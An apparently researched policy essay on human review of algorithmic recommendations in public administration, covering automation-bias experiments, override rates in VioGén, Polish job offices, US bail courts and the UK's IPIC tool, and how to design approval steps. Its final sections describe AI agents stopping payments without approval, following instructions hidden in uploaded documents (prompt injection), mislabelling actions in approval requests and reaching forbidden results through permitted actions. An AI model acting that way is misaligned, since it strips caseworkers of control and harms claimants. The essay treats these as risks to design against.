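Officials differ from online volunteers in their training and in what they expect to be responsible for. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, a group somewhat closer to officials, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university.

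Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the advice against a guide. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

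These rates look low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and views on AI. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a caseworker often sees the software's recommendation first.

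Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. People who enter West Point may also differ from other students before any training.

Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so paying attention to test results, which is usually sensible, did not help here. A caseworker who reads that a tool "has undergone extensive testing" faces a similar problem, because the statement contains no information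 about the file on the screen.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnosis, which concerns a fact that someone could in principle establish, from predicting what people will do. Studies that find automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in a cockpit or a disease in a patient. Studies of predictions more often find the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. Checking whether a claimant has undeclared earnings is diagnosis, so the benefits office may have more reason to worry about automation bias than the weak effects in bail hearings suggest.

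People also need to see evidence against a recommendation to notice that it is wrong. The Dutch participants saw the human resources officer's view beside the score, so they could hardly overlook the disagreement. A caseworker who sees only the recommendation has nothing to compare it with.

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation, with the help of a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. They need a supervisor's approval not to investigate some high-risk reports. After the tool went into use, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused it to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

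The workers did not need to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, and presumably the score sometimes did not fit what they knew. This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real decisions, but many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the fault did not affect cases at random. Workers also had good reasons to depart from a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

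The effort needed to disagree seems to have deterred the Allegheny workers less than it did the people checking emissions figures, even though asking a supervisor for approval is surely more trouble than entering a number. Perhaps people put up with more trouble when a child's safety is at stake than when they are earning about £2 for an online task. If so, a low-stakes experiment could exaggerate how much extra work deters officials.

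Personal accountability can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias, and suggest that this matters for experts in the public eye, such as elected judges. But the effect probably depends on what officials have to account for. If caseworkers must justify only the payments they continue, their safest choice is to agree with any recommendation to stop a payment, whereas having to explain each wrong decision to a tribunal gives them more reason to check the file.

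### A caseworker in the third year

The people checking emissions figures spent about nine minutes on the ten tables, and the cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes. A caseworker in the third year of using a tool has seen thousands of recommendations, so they could easily be better or worse at noticing errors than the people in these experiments.

Experiments also contain far more errors than most working systems. At least four of the ten emissions figures were wrong, as was about half of the advice to the cadets. In the benefits office, an official who checked properly would come across four or five errors a week if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, and about one if 1% were. Staying alert for one error a week differs from finding four in nine minutes, and very few participants in a short experiment have time to become bored or complacent.

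Officials may be less likely to notice wrong recommendations from a system with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that civil servants may defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well. Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong did not affect how people handled the next seven, but three suggestions are too few to show the effect of years of experience with a system.

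Officials' skills may also decline as they use AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after using it for three months. It is still unclear how far this result applies outside medicine, including to benefits work. An experiment that only asks newcomers to check advice cannot detect such a decline, because it does not measure how well people work unaided.

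Long experience could also make a caseworker better at noticing errors. After three years, for example, a caseworker may know that the tool confuses people with common surnames and check those files first. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Releases rose at first, but Stevenson found that most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Judges seem to have followed the tool's recommendations less over time.

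A caseworker can learn where the tool fails only by finding out which recommendations were wrong. If a separate team handles appeals and never reports the results, the caseworker may approve the same kind of error for years and believe the tool has an excellent record. Errors of omission are even harder to learn from, because a claimant who missed out on a disability supplement may never have known to ask for it.

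## What override rates show

Caseworkers may never learn which recommendations were wrong, but agency logs usually show which ones they rejected. Auditors and journalists therefore often use the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject or change, to judge whether people are really in control. A very low rate can mean that officials approve whatever appears on the screen, as critics suspect, but it can also mean that officials check every file carefully and the system is almost always correct.

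### Two caseworkers with the same rate

Suppose Adams and Baker each receive 1,000 recommendations on whether to stop a payment, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong.

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 70 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Override rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Correct decisions | 885 | 965 |

If they had approved everything, each would have made 900 correct decisions. Baker's overrides add 65 to that number, while Adams's subtract 15. The general formula is:

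correct decisions = *N* − *E* + *w* − *r*

Here *N* is the number of recommendations, *E* is the number of wrong ones, and *w* and *r* are the numbers of wrong and right recommendations that the official overrides. The formula assumes that each case has only two possible outcomes, such as stopping or continuing a payment, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. If there are more outcomes, an official can replace one wrong answer with another, so *w* should count only the errors that the official corrects. The formula also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it does not work for a minister choosing between childcare schemes.

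Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Of the recommendations Adams overrode, 40% were wrong, compared with the 10% expected from picking files at random. Adams can evidently spot errors, but still makes fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted every recommendation. The overrides might still be worthwhile if the 30 errors Adams corrected would have left families without rent money and the 45 new errors only let small overpayments run for another month.

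An agency can learn something from the override rate if it also knows how often the system is wrong. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officials override 1%, at least 9% of decisions must be wrong, even if every override is correct. At Adams and Baker's override rate of 7.5%, between 2.5% and 17.5% of decisions could be wrong.

### How VioGén scores risk

The best-known override rate in government probably comes from VioGén. Police in Spain, except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, have used it since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner will suffer more of it. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon or has threatened suicide. The software then adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total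 into a risk level.

In an earlier version of the form, a score of up to about 9.4 meant "unappreciated" risk, medium risk began at about 21.9, and extreme risk began at about 45.3. The designers wanted few women in danger to fall below the lowest threshold. They also wanted the number of women at each level to suit the resources available to protect them, so a "low" rating partly reflects the size of Spain's police force.

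The level determines the protection a woman receives. A 2024 New York Times investigation reported that women with low scores mainly got follow-up calls, while those with higher scores got police patrols and, in extreme cases, 24-hour surveillance. VioGén uses a fixed statistical formula, not machine learning, but the officer still has to decide whether to trust the result, as someone using a more sophisticated system would.

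### Where the 95% comes from

Officials told the Times that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) gives the same figure and attributes it to a 2014 study, and Eticas traces it to work by Zurita Bayona from that year. The interior ministry has since changed the form, and in 2019 it added a separate homicide scale that automatically raises some scores. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) still relies on the 95% figure to criticise how officers used VioGén before its 2025 overhaul. There seems to be no newer public figure.

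The number would have been hard to interpret even in 2014, because Eticas describes it in two different ways. It writes in one place that officers keep the score in 95% of cases, and in another that 95% of officers do not alter it. If a few officers raise scores often and the rest never do, the police may have a training problem that would not show up in the average over all cases.

Both the protocol that Eticas examined and the current one also let officers raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high must leave it unchanged, and the statistics count this as acceptance.

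However, officers influence the score before they see it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay (*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, 2025) that practically every item on the form requires some judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. The current protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), lets officers complete the initial form as often as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the court file. An officer surprised by a low score might reconsider two answers and get a higher score, which would then look like one the officer had accepted. The 95% may therefore understate how much judgment the police exercise.

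Other evidence is less favourable to the officers. Eticas cites research which found that officers relied more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This is more informative than the 95% figure, because there is no obvious reason why the formula would have become more accurate just as officers became busier. A police union told the Times that some officers had more than 100 women to look after. Raising a woman's score also creates work for the officer's unit, since the protection measures for each level are mandatory.

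### The review of 98 killings

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the score, and seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. The police noted in their report that she had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the Times that the police had not interviewed them.

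The Times looked for similar cases in reports by a Spanish judicial agency, which gave the risk scores of 98 women whom partners or former partners later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Since 2007, 247 women had been killed after a VioGén assessment, but the ministry declined to disclose their scores, so Sanz Gallardo's figure of 55 of 247 uses the wrong denominator. The ministry objected that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

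The scores do separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, though this does not help a woman whose score was wrong. The Times put the share of active cases with little predicted risk at 83%. If the scores contained no information, one would expect roughly 81 of the 98 women killed to have been in the lowest levels, but 55 were. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues make the same point with rates. Between 2013 and 2015, killings occurred in about 0.01% of cases at the lowest level and 0.32% of those rated high.

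The 98 cases also do not show whether better overrides would have saved anyone. To find out, we would need to know how many of the 55 files contained a warning an attentive officer could have noticed, and how many similar warnings appeared in the files of women who came to no further harm. The homicide scale gives an idea of the second number. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that in an average year about 16 of the women killed had previously reported their attacker, and that the scale would flag 13 of them at best. In 2024 it was flagging about 11,000 cases. Extra police protection for all these women might be reasonable if Spain had enough officers, but the team considers it indefensible to jail about 850 men before trial for each killing prevented.

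Killings are therefore too rare to show which officers override well. New reports of violence are much more common. According to ministry figures in the Times, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. An agency could learn more from these cases, although some women do not report a second attack.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that women born outside Spain were overrepresented at the lowest risk levels. Yet among women who had reported violence, those born abroad were killed at about five times the rate of those born in Spain, relative to population. The ministry says the scores are low because women born abroad report fewer new attacks after their first complaint, but that could also mean they are less willing to return to the police. A 95% acceptance rate doesn't show whether officers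 might be correcting this problem by raising these women's scores more often than other women's, or adding to it by raising them less often.

### The 2025 overhaul

The ministry approved VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. It abolished the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", partly because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks. Every woman in the system is now rated at least low risk. Police must also enter more information about each victim, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

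Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform gives officers more room for judgment. The protocol describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. But officers may still only raise the score, and only because of signs that the form does not cover. They may add protection measures to those set for each level, but may not leave any out.

The reform could also increase the acceptance rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Before it, an officer who raised a woman from the lowest level to "low" counted as overriding the system. Now the software rates her "low" from the start, and an officer who makes the same judgement counts as accepting its rating. An acceptance rate of 97% next year would therefore not by itself show that the police had become less careful.

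### Clerks in Poland and judges in the United States

Polish employment offices had an even lower override rate. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their interview answers, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The explanations included lack of time, fear of what supervisors would think and a belief that the software was objective.

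In this case the rate is fairly strong evidence that the clerks left errors in place, because a short interview is unlikely to predict people's job prospects with 99% accuracy. If only 5% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks left at least four-fifths of those errors uncorrected. Clerks who disagreed with a profile might have changed the interview answers instead, as a Spanish officer could, and override statistics would not count those changes. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found in 2018 that the scheme lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government abandoned it the following year.

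American judges override risk scores much more often. Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits after the scores became mandatory. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges there were more likely to depart from the default of no cash bail for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, which made their overrides a source of unequal treatment.

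In a later study of Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar ones in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that this is because a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the official tool supported release. A judge might therefore accept a recommendation without finding it convincing, and a police officer who leaves a low VioGén score unchanged can defend that decision in the same way. Some agencies also make it more work to disagree than to agree, as the UK Home Office does with its IPIC tool for immigration enforcement, so a low override rate may partly reflect officials avoiding paperwork.

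In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

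In that court system, encouraging every judge to override more often would probably have made decisions worse. An agency that sets a minimum override rate to prove its officials are in control runs the same risk. Adams and Baker could meet a 7.5% target by rejecting 75 recommendations at random, but each would then make only about 840 correct decisions.

### How often people follow human advice

An acceptance rate of 95% sounds extreme partly because few people know how often officials follow advice from other people. The acting chairman of the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research and culture, testified in a lawsuit over the mass termination of grants that NEH chairs accepted their expert council's recommendations "more than 90 percent of the time". Judge McMahon cites this testimony in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

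By law, the chair normally has to wait for the council's recommendation before deciding on an application, but does not have to follow it. Outside experts and the agency's staff assess each application before the council reviews it. The acting chairman explained that chairs accept the advice because they trust this process. That seems a sensible reason, and the percentage alone does not show that the council was really running the agency.

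The comparison is limited because the figure is one official's estimate, and the chairs, too, may have approved some applications without much thought. A chair who doubts a recommendation can also ask the council for its reasons, whereas Martínez Garay notes that the ministry keeps VioGén's current formula secret, so an officer can see which boxes are ticked but not how much each one counted. Still, officials evidently accept more than nine in ten recommendations from people too, so a similar rate for software is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

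It also matters how often officials would have reached the same conclusion unaided. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions matched about 75% of the recommendations when the judge saw them, and about 70% when the judge did not. Agreement can even occur by chance. If an officer and a computer each picked 85% of women at random to rate as low risk and rated the rest as higher risk, they would agree in about 75% of cases.

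### Telling earned trust from routine approval

The time officials spend on each file is the easiest evidence to collect. In the benefits office, a proper check takes 20 minutes, so a caseworker who typically approves a recommendation after 30 seconds is not doing one. A longer time is weaker evidence of a proper check, because the caseworker may have left the file open during lunch. It would be more useful to see whether the caseworker opened the tax record, and whether they spent longer on files with contradictory evidence.

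An agency can also plant recommendations that it knows to be wrong, count how many of them officials catch, and cancel the rest before they take effect. This measures the share of errors that officials catch, which the override rate does not. If the planted errors were like the system's real ones, Adams would catch about 30% of them and Baker about 70%. The agency needs to plant a fair number, since a caseworker who catches 16 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 58% to 92%. It should include both misapplied rules and wrong dates, because people catch them at very different rates. Planting fictional victims in VioGén would take police time away from real victims, so practice files would be safer there.

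The agency has to find out what happened in overridden cases to learn how many correct recommendations an official rejects, because planted errors do not show this. An experienced colleague could re-examine Adams's 75 overrides and would find that 45 were mistakes. The colleague should also check a random sample of the recommendations Adams accepted, about 7.6% of which would be wrong, compared with 3.2% of those Baker accepted. Tribunal rulings would also help, but only for claimants who appealed.

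Outcomes are harder to interpret when the decision changes them. Martínez Garay reports that fewer than 20% of women with a VioGén score of medium or above suffered a new attack. Some of these scores were presumably too high, but in other cases protection may have prevented an attack. One study compared protected women with 194 women who had some predicted risk but whose cases the police had closed without protection. New violence occurred in 13.6% of the protected cases and 38.7% of the others. The benefit of protection is probably smaller than this gap, because the unprotected group included only cases that the police had reopened after a new complaint.

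The same problem affects overrides. If an officer raises a woman's score from low to high and nothing happens to her, either the officer was wrong or the patrols kept her safe. But if the women whose scores officers raised reported more new violence than women whose scores stayed low, despite the extra protection, that would be good evidence that the officers had noticed a danger the formula missed.

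The ministry probably has the data to make this comparison, since the police must fill in a new form whenever a woman reports another attack, but outside researchers do not. When Martínez Garay's team asked for samples, the first contained nothing on repeat violence. The second included a count of follow-up forms, but officers also complete these for other reasons, and the ministry warned that the forms outnumbered violent repeat attacks by about two to one.

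## Building the step from recommendation to action

An agency that finds its officials missing errors can train them or give them more time. It can also redesign the approval step, the point in a procedure where a recommendation goes no further until an official accepts it. The design affects how easily officials can check the evidence and reject a recommendation, and how easily they can accept dozens in a row without checking.

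### The parts of an approval step

Suppose the benefits software recommends stopping a payment. The payment system will carry out an instruction to do so from any user account with the right credential, such as a password or digital key. If only caseworkers' accounts have one, the claimant keeps receiving money until a caseworker acts. If the recommendation software has one too, only its own code makes it wait for approval, and a faulty update could remove that step.

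The order of information on the screen can also affect what a caseworker notices. A caseworker who first reads "stop payment: undeclared income of £4,200" may search the file for the £4,200, while one who reads the file first may notice the employer's letter about back pay. The agency also decides how much work it takes to accept or reject a recommendation, and what the log records. An entry of "approved 14:32" does not show whether the caseworker opened the letter. The agency can restart a stopped payment within a day, but it cannot restore a tenancy the claimant has lost in the meantime.

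The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Officials need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

An approval screen does not ensure that the person using it has the right intentions. The EDPS cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

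### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a UK Home Office tool that recommends people for immigration enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International spent about a year obtaining the tool's manuals, which the Home Office released with many redactions. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* describes what they contain.

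The Home Office first piloted the tool in 2016. Like VioGén, it uses fixed rules instead of machine learning. Different sets of rules pick out people for different steps, such as preparing their removal from the UK or detaining them when they report to the authorities. Another set recommends sharing people's details with other public bodies, which may then charge them for hospital care or stop their benefits.

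A caseworker sees tabs with the person's details, documents, family status, vulnerabilities and any barriers to removal. Some of the manuals also call for checking the main casework databases. The caseworker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or, under most of the rules, puts it on hold. Several sets of rules treat accepting and rejecting differently.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
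| Reason | None | One from a menu, with an optional written explanation |
| Time to change the answer | 5 days | 20 days |
| Further work | Enter the action in the casework system | Update records so that the same recommendation does not return |

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design invites officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. Picking a reason from a menu takes only seconds, so that step alone seems a fairly weak deterrent to rejecting one, but having to update another database may discourage a caseworker with a long queue. The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous process. That could mean officials were checking less, or the rules were selecting more suitable cases.

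The time limits are harder to defend. A caseworker has five days to correct a mistaken acceptance and 20 to correct a mistaken rejection, although a wrong acceptance can lead to someone's detention and a wrong rejection mostly delays enforcement. The person concerned cannot use those five days to object either, because, according to Privacy International, the Home Office does not tell people how it uses the tool in their case.

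### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

The Home Office defended IPIC in a freedom of information dispute before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant, and that an accepted action happens only once staff enter it in the casework system.

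At least one manual supports the Home Office against the claim in Privacy International's submission that accepting a recommendation leads to the action. Staff who accept a recommendation for digital reporting, a way of meeting bail conditions, must then set the person up themselves. This extra step protects the person only if someone thinks about the case again, and not if the caseworker who clicked "accept" simply types the same answer into a second system.

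The statement about targets is also narrower than it sounds, since it covers the share of recommendations that staff accept, not the number of cases they must process. The EDPS describes how Australian officials approved many of Robodebt's notices without proper review, partly because management had set volume targets. Under one IPIC manual, managers must also inform the team in charge of the rules if caseworkers reject "too many" cases, but the manual doesn't give a number. This is a sensible way to find a faulty rule, but a caseworker who hears about it might take it as a warning.

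The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's explanation, but ruled only on whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, not on whether the reviews were meaningful. Privacy International raised that question in a data protection complaint on 18 August 2025. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported an investigation in its headline but quoted no statement from the regulator about one.

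There seems to have been no ruling since. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published in late October, still lists IPIC among the tools the Home Office is trialling or using.

The EDPS would probably be harder to satisfy than the Commissioner was. Its paper offers no legal interpretation and has no force in the UK, but it recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

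### Missing options and wrong records

A caseworker may know the right decision but have no way to enter it in the system. The Home Office had a tool for its quarterly reviews of people who wore GPS tags on immigration bail. The tool could recommend keeping the ankle tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner, but it could not recommend ending the tracking. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether tagging was proportionate at all, yet Privacy International found that the tool produced no form for removing the tracking condition.

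The Home Office says it used this tool in every case during twelve weeks of 2023. In that time, it carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking in about 16 of them (0.9%). The law generally requires tracking for people who face deportation, unless it would be impractical or breach their human rights, so the right number may have been low anyway. But a caseworker who thought the tracking should end had to work around the form to say so. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient.

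Officials also need a way to correct the records behind a recommendation. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns Helios, a separate system that the Home Office introduced in October 2024. Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Under the new system, only the owner of the original data could correct them, and border staff had no proper way to report a mistake. The department had told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong.

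In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Inaccurate information led border officials to wrongly detain people for extra checks.

The benefits office could have the same problem with two claimants who share a name. A caseworker who rejects the recommendation protects the claimant this month, but unless someone also separates the two records, the software may make the same recommendation next month to a colleague who accepts it.

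### Reasons for accepting

An obvious way to balance accepting and rejecting a recommendation is to require a reason for both. This would also help people who appeal. Privacy International quotes lawyers for people affected by IPIC as saying that officials sometimes accept the tool's recommendations without giving reasons. A tribunal then has little to examine except the recommendation itself.

The extra work would probably change officials' behaviour. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people marked fewer figures as wrong when they also had to enter the correct one, so a similar burden on accepting recommendations might make officials slower to accept them. It could also lead officials to reject sound recommendations to save time, so accepting and rejecting should take about the same amount of work. At two minutes each, giving reasons for 450 files would take 15 hours a week,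 a tenth of the benefits office's review time.

Officials may also stop thinking about the reasons they give. The IPIC evaluation found that users chose "not listed" from the menu disproportionately often, and recommended changing the list. If caseworkers can write "evidence reviewed, recommendation appropriate", they will soon copy and paste it from one case to the next. It would be better to ask for a detail found only in the file, such as the date of the payslip that shows current earnings. Caseworkers would then have to look for the payslip, and might find that there isn't one.

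The State of Oregon relies more on the reviewer's conscience. Before releasing an AI output, the reviewer must confirm that it is factually correct and appropriate for its use, and that they will stand behind it. Oregon asks agencies to specify what people must review, who may do it and who gives final approval, but leaves the review log optional. Often an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is enough. This saves staff a lot of paperwork on routine documents. But when an agency stops someone's benefit, a signature identifies who accepted responsibility and doesn't record what they checked.

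### Deciding before seeing the advice

The benefits office could hide the recommendation until the caseworker has read the file and recorded a provisional answer. The caseworker then confirms the answer if it matches the recommendation, and otherwise looks again or asks a colleague. The EDPS suggests this order for work that is not urgent, and notes that some radiologists already give their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

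Bad advice can still mislead people who answer before seeing it. The South Korean pension savers and the West Point cadets had both answered before they saw any AI advice, and it still changed some of their answers. But those comparisons included no one who saw the advice first, so the results do not show how many more people would have gone wrong in that order.

Recording caseworkers' first answers also shows the agency how often they would have agreed with the software anyway, which an override rate cannot show, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. If a caseworker switches to the software's answer in 95 of 100 disagreements, either the software is excellent or the caseworker has stopped trusting their own reading of the file. The agency can re-examine a few of those files to find out which.

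Hiding the recommendation achieves little if caseworkers receive only files that the software has flagged, because they know before opening a file that it was flagged for possible undeclared income. An IPIC caseworker in a group that handles removals likewise knows what the tool has recommended for everyone in the queue. The benefits office could mix in unflagged files, perhaps one in five. This would use 90 of its 450 weekly checks, but some of those would reveal errors of omission, such as the claimant who should have been getting a disability supplement.

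### A second approver

For serious actions, an agency can require two officials to approve. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. People in the emissions experiment caught 31% of mistakes about how a rule applies, so on the same assumption two people would catch about 52%. Both figures are optimistic because an error that confuses one official will often confuse another.

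The second official may also check less carefully because the first has already approved. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first decision, from parallel review, where neither knows the other's answer. It considers sequential review good for accountability and for cases that allow time for reflection, while parallel review keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. Parallel review seems safer for decisions to stop a benefit, at least until the two officials disagree and have to talk.

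A second approver should be able to correct mistakes in either direction. According to Privacy International, the quality check in the Home Office's reviews of GPS tags could send back a decision to move someone off an ankle tag. If the caseworker had kept the tag on, the check apparently produced only a report with feedback. A check like that can stop officials from being too lenient but does little for someone wearing a tag without good reason.

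Double approval also takes time. With a fixed 150 hours, the benefits office could have two officials check each of 225 random files and stop about 11 errors a week, or have one official check each of 450 files and stop about 18. It therefore makes sense to reserve the second official for acts that would do serious harm if wrong.

### Auditing the speed of approvals

An agency can sometimes show from case counts and working hours alone that officials could not have reviewed their cases properly. A caseworker who accepted 84 recommendations in a seven-hour day spent an average of at most five minutes on each, even without a lunch break. IPIC managers can already produce reports of all activity over a week, a month or six months, so the Home Office could make this calculation for every team.

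More detailed logs show patterns that an average hides. An auditor might find that a caseworker accepts 40 recommendations in the last half hour of every Friday. Those files would be a good place to start a review, though the pattern does not prove that the decisions were wrong. The EDPS recommends regular audits by outsiders, who would also examine how uncritically officials rely on the system and whether its interface, their training and the organisation's culture allow them to disagree.

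A compulsory wait is a poor way to make caseworkers review files carefully. If the "accept" button does not work for the first three minutes, a caseworker can answer emails until it does, and the average review time will still look good in an audit. Punishing caseworkers who decide quickly would teach the others to leave files open longer. If a whole team takes 30 seconds per file, the most likely cause is its caseload, which the caseworkers did not set.

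### Stopping the system

A caseworker who notices the same-name error in ten files can reject those ten recommendations, but colleagues will still receive others with the same error. Someone needs the power to suspend the system, and caseworkers need a quick way to reach that person, who should not be a manager whose bonus depends on the number of payments stopped. Oregon's guidance connects human review to a US risk framework that calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose results do not match its intended use.

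The agency can agree beforehand on what triggers a suspension, such as more than five errors in a week's random sample of 100 files. Otherwise the manager has to argue for a suspension just as the backlog is growing. Payments should continue by default during the suspension, because a claimant should not lose money while the office works out what went wrong.

In April 2018, the Home Office suspended a range of immigration sanctions after the Windrush scandal, in which it had wrongly treated long-settled people, many from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants. It reintroduced the sanctions three months later with added safeguards. The department could therefore suspend sanctions when it chose to, but it did so only after a national scandal.

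### Permissions for AI agents

So far, the benefits software only makes recommendations. An AI agent could read the file, write to the claimant and stop the payment itself, so the agency has to decide which of these actions the agent's account will allow. If the account has permission to stop payments, an instruction such as "ask a caseworker before stopping a payment" won't reliably prevent the agent from acting alone. The agent may misapply the instruction, or follow a contrary one that someone has hidden in an uploaded document, an attack known as prompt injection.

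It is safer to give the agent an account that can read files and save drafts but has no credential for stopping payments. The caseworker then submits the order from their own account. The agent must not be able to use that account, or the log will attribute payments the agent stopped to the caseworker, even if the caseworker was on holiday.

Some agencies will want the agent to carry out an action once an official has approved it. In that case, the payment system can require a single-use approval that names the official, the claimant and the exact action, so that the agent cannot use it for a different claimant or a larger deduction. The approval should also lapse if the file changes, because the claimant may upload the letter about back pay an hour after the caseworker approves the deduction.

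The payment system should generate the description on the approval screen from the command it has received, and list the consequences. If the agent writes the request, it may describe an action as "update income record" when the update will also end the payment.

An agent can also cause a forbidden result through permitted actions. Suppose an agent is allowed to correct income figures but not to stop payments, and the payment system automatically stops paying anyone whose income is above a limit. The agent can then stop someone's payments by changing their income figure. This happened in the Canadian example, where an agent's replies closed clients' cases. An agency has to trace what each permitted action sets off in other systems, which is tedious when some of those systems are decades old.

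### Too many requests

A cautious agency may make the AI agent ask a caseworker's permission for every action. Suppose each case involves 12 actions, only one of which affects the claimant. At 20 cases a day, the caseworker gets 240 requests, 220 of them for harmless actions like opening a tax record or saving a draft. At 15 seconds each, the harmless requests take 55 minutes a day. The caseworker may also get so used to clicking "yes" that they approve the 20 requests to stop a payment, which arrive in the same box, without checking them.

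Proper checks on those 20 cases would take six hours and 40 minutes, which would leave no time for the rest. The agency should give standing permission for the harmless actions, log them, and make the serious requests look different. For example, it might put the approval button inside the file, so that the caseworker has to open the file to approve the request.

Officials' attention may fade if the agent is nearly always right. Planting errors in its recommendations may help keep them alert, and can also measure how many mistakes they catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes X-ray screening software that inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells operators whether they spotted them.

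### Approving in batches

Officials can approve some acts in batches instead of individually. When benefits rise by 3% each April, an official who checks the formula, the total cost and a few dozen unusual cases probably does more good than one who approves 50,000 increases separately. Batch approval suits acts that follow the same simple rule, do little harm when wrong and are easy to reverse.

| Act by the agent | Harm if wrong | Suitable approval |
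|---|---|---|
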